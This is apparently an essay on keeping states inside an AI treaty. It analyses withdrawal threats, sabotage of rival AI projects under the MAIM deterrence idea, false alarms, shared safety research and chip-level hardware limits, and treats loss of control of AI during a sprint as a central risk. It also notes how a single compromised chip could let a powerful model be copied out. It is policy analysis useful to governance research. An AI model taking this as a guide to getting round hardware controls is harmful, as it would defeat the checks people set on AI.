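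A government in an AI treaty could send inspectors home, restart a banned data centre or give notice of withdrawal, and then demand more chips or an end to sanctions. Suppose staying in the treaty is worth 0.5 to each of two states, and the first wants a concession that would transfer 0.05 to it from the second. If the first state were certain to get the concession, it would accept up to a 9% risk of catastrophe. The second would rather concede than face a risk above 10%. If both thought a step carried an 8% risk, the threat would fail, but the second state would give in if it thought the risk was 20%.

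The less frightened side has the advantage in this kind of bargaining, so a leader who is afraid has a reason to hide it. Hiding it would damage the treaty even if neither side left, because each side needs to know that the other is afraid.

North Korea has used withdrawal as leverage. In March 1993, it gave the three months' notice that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The following year, the United States promised it fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. North Korea left in 2003, claiming it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice.

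The North Korean threat won concessions, and those concessions brought several years of restraint, so granting them was not obviously a mistake. But conceding to one member of an AI treaty would show the others that they can gain by giving notice of withdrawal. Refusing is also risky, since a leader who had made the threat publicly might carry it out to save face. Even a bluff could start a race if the other members took it seriously and prepared to sprint themselves.

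### Why rivals would attack a careless sprint

A sprint threatens other states with domination if it succeeds and with loss of control of AI if it fails. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another paper from MIRI, notes that either fear could lead a state to sabotage its rival's AI projects.

How much the second fear adds depends on what the rival cares about. Suppose the sprinting state will win if it keeps control, and a strike on its data centres would restore the treaty unless it led to a war as bad as loss of control. A rival that values the treaty at 0.5 and defeat at 0.2, as in the earlier example, would accept up to a 60% risk of such a war to stop a perfectly safe sprint, and up to 78% to stop one with a 45% danger of loss of control. Fear of defeat therefore accounts for most of the risk this rival would accept.

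A rival that cares mainly about survival might value the treaty at 0.94 and defeat at 0.9. It would accept only about a 4% risk of war to stop a safe sprint, but 47% to stop the dangerous one. A state that left a treaty and visibly skipped its safety work would therefore give even its least ambitious rivals a strong reason to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a strategy on this kind of threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as they call it, any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals might start by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy*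 recommends that states explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack. But under MAIM, a state attacks first, before its rival's project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. They think the clearest reason to attack would be an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their successors without human help. This is the most plausible route to dominance and also a plausible route to loss of control, so they expect it to alarm even the sprinting state's allies.

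Critics doubt that states could agree on when to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and its rivals must be able to explain that line, monitor it, and respond if it is crossed. The rivals must also be willing to respond. The harm from the response must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state's leaders must take both into account. MIRI thinks MAIM is weakest on red lines because AI systems take over research gradually, so a state can approach the limit in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack.

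According to the critique, the argument is also circular. Supporters say the threat of sabotage would persuade states to allow inspections, but rivals may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They add that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. That time could be much shorter after a treaty that let computing power accumulate.

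An AI treaty would remove part of this difficulty, because a state that announces its withdrawal and refuses to give up its chips has crossed an obvious line. MIRI recommends drawing red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, both of which a treaty would restrict. The threat of sabotage might therefore deter open exit better than it would deter a race with no treaty. But it could also encourage a state to cheat in secret, and then the same difficulty would return.

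### Mistaken attacks and failed ones

Secret cheating is hard to recognise. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than competing American models. A state could also mistakenly attack a rival that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud computing service.

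False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. If there is a 1% chance in any year that a rival is secretly sprinting, and intelligence agencies would notice 90% of sprints but raise a false alarm in 5% of years without one, only about 15% of alarms would be real. Arnold fears that each side might also attack because it expects the other to attack first.

The unilateralist's curse applies to sabotage too. If five members can each attack a suspected cheat, the decision falls to whichever is most alarmed. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring several members to agree before anyone attacks, but they might agree too late to stop a fast sprint.

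Sabotage also might not work. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved copy of the model. In tabletop exercises described in MIRI's critique, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

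Hendrycks and Khoja think this underrates how fragile AI projects are. The largest data centres give off so much heat that developers cannot easily hide them underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if better security protected projects from cyberattack and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

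A sprinting state could also deter the attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also observed that governments regarded training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. The taboo against attacking data centres has since weakened, because Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though neither country has nuclear weapons.

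### Does sabotage replace self-deterrence?

The threat of sabotage could replace self-deterrence for a leader who dismisses the danger of a sprint. Such a leader would stay in the treaty to avoid losing data centres. The selection effect makes these leaders the most likely to leave, so deterring them is the best reason for a treaty to include the threat.

Other leaders take the danger seriously, but not enough to stay in the treaty because of it alone. For them, the threat supports self-deterrence by lowering the chance of winning, so a smaller danger is enough to make leaving a bad bet.

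But sabotage that only delays a sprint could make the sprint more dangerous. In the earlier time budget, a state with a six-month lead had just under three months for safety work. An attack that set it back two months would leave it less than one. The state might also hide its project from outside reviewers, spread it across many sites and rush to finish before the next attack. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could stop its rivals from attacking, which is another reason to hurry.

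Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threat of sabotage halves the chance that a state with a short lead exits, from 8% to 4%, but raises the chance that an exit ends in an AI catastrophe from 45% to 60%. The total risk of an AI catastrophe falls from 3.6% to 2.4%. If another 30% of exits ended in nuclear war instead, the combined risk of catastrophe would be back at 3.6%.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) modelled the race as a series of games. Letting players strike first made the situation less stable, while adding dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Shared danger may therefore be more useful as a reason to negotiate than to attack.

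Mazarr proposes replacing the threat of sabotage with restraint and resilience. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely, stay roughly level in AI, and make their societies harder to harm. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment that would let one side dominate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to use resilience to discourage conflict without slowing American progress.

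Resilience could help an AI treaty by making defeat less frightening. In the earlier example, winning was worth 1 and defeat 0.2. If every state became harder to dominate, winning might be worth only 0.8 and defeat 0.4. The danger threshold would stay at about 17% for a state that expected its rival to remain in the treaty, but would fall from 77% to 53% for a state that expected its rival to leave. The second state would therefore be less likely to join a dangerous race out of fear. But if data centres were well protected, the other members would also find it harder to stop them if their owner began a sprint.

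### Sharing evidence of the danger

If states leave because they underrate the danger, treaty members could try to correct the mistake. Scientists from several countries could run the same experiments on misaligned models and report the results to their own governments. A leader who suspects that a foreign warning is a trick might believe the same warning from scientists at home. Each government would also learn that the others had seen the evidence, and so would have more reason to expect restraint from them.

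But the experiments could also persuade a doubtful government that superintelligence was possible, and tempt it to sprint. The members could publish only the failures and keep the methods secret, but then their scientists could not repeat one another's work and might not believe the results.

Honest research might also find that the danger is smaller than people feared. A government that stays in the treaty only while it puts the danger above 17% would leave if convincing evidence lowered its estimate from 25% to 10%. Hiding such evidence would be a poor solution, because a state that discovered it on its own would have reason both to leave and to distrust the other members.

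### Better safety research makes a sprint safer and more tempting

Joint safety research creates the sharpest conflict because it makes a sprint less likely to end in loss of control, which weakens the fear that keeps states in the treaty.

The state with a short lead had an 8% chance of leaving and a 45% chance of then losing control. If research cut the danger of losing control to 15%, the chance of leaving would have to triple, to 24%, before the total risk was as high as before. If research cut the danger to 5%, the chance of leaving would have to rise to 72%. A major advance would therefore probably reduce the total risk even if it made the treaty much less stable. A modest advance could increase the total risk. For example, cutting the danger from 45% to 30% would do so if the chance of leaving rose above 12%.

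A state's exit could hurt the other members whether it lost control of its new AI or kept it. If the danger fell to 15% and the chance of an exit rose to 20%, the total risk would drop from 3.6% to 3%, but the chance that a state left and kept control of its AI would rise from 4.4% to 17%. Humanity would be slightly safer, but the remaining members would be much more likely to face a dominant rival. They might then hesitate to share their best safety work, even though withholding it would make an eventual sprint more dangerous for them too.

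Members could partly avoid this conflict by choosing what to work on first. A safety method that takes two years to apply would help a cautious treaty project but would not fit into a six-month lead. Better ways to detect misalignment would also help, because a sprinting state might learn from them that its system was unsafe without learning how to build a safe one. But nobody can reliably ensure that research produces only slow methods, and a method that takes two years at first may take two months once AI systems can do most of the work.

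Joint research can also make staying more attractive, because members who expect to share the benefits of safe superintelligence later give up less by waiting. In the earlier example, raising the value of staying from 0.5 to 0.55 would lower the danger threshold from 17% to about 8%. A state would then stay in the treaty even if research had reduced the danger to 10%.

### Notice periods and faster detection

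A notice period gives other members time to talk a state out of leaving or to prepare for its sprint. It also makes an open exit less surprising, so the other members are less likely to panic. The draft treaty from MIRI's team would also use its 12-month withdrawal period to take away the departing state's means of sprinting.

During the notice period, the state's rivals could prepare sprints of their own. That would shorten its lead, making exit less attractive but also giving the state less time for safety work if it went ahead. A long notice period might even lead an ambitious state to skip the notice and start in secret. The members could instead require a state that gives notice to show them its safety plans, and promise not to attack it while it complies. A sincere but frightened government might accept that offer, but one that intended to win by surprise would not.

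Faster detection has a similar drawback. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that faster detection matters most when the danger is moderate, because members then stay partly for fear of how others would respond. Suppose a state is two months ahead and could hide its sprint for four more. If its rivals would start sprinting as soon as they noticed, its effective lead is six months. Cutting the detection lag to two weeks reduces that lead to two and a half months. Many states would then decide not to sprint, but any that did would have almost no time to be careful.

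Arnold notes that a state can use inspections both to check on a rival and to steal its methods. The theft could shorten the rival's lead, and the thief might start a sprint of its own. Inspectors could reduce this risk by measuring how much computing power a data centre uses without seeing the models inside, but they would then miss advances in software.

### Building limits into the chips

Treaty members could also limit what a state can do with its chips after it leaves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip with a small extra processor, sealed inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor would let the owner prove how the chip had been used, and could block forbidden uses. If most of a state's chips had this protection, the state would have to sprint with whatever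 unprotected chips it had kept or made.

Governments would worry that the other side had built in a hidden way to switch off their chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make one of two processors in a device, which would lock if the two disagreed. Each bloc could also design the casing for the other's chips, since each would want one its rival could not open. An international body would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices.

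Such testing would be much better at preventing a sprint than a theft. If inspectors examined one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a more than 99.9% chance if there were 10,000. A sprint would need a very large number of chips, but copying a powerful model out of the protected system might require only one compromised device, which inspectors would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding.

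How the limits affect the danger of a sprint depends on how much computing power they leave a defector. A state with too few working chips to stay ahead of its rivals has no prospect of winning, so it would not have much reason to leave unless it acted out of fear. If the limits only cut a defector's lead from a year to three months, they could make sprints fewer but more reckless. Chips that stopped working three weeks after an exit would be especially risky if a sprint might succeed in that time, because the state would have to rush to finish before they shut down.

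Treaty members could use the chips to require safety work as well as to restrict computing power. Aarne and Petrie discuss binding safety commitments for the data centres that train and test AI. For example, chips might halt a large training run until the developer had completed certain tests, even if the developer's government had left the treaty. This would make a sprint slower and safer, avoiding much of the conflict that joint safety research creates. It would work only if the state could not defeat the protection or find enough unprotected chips elsewhere. Members would also have to choose the tests years in advance, before anyone knew what kind of system a sprinting state would build.
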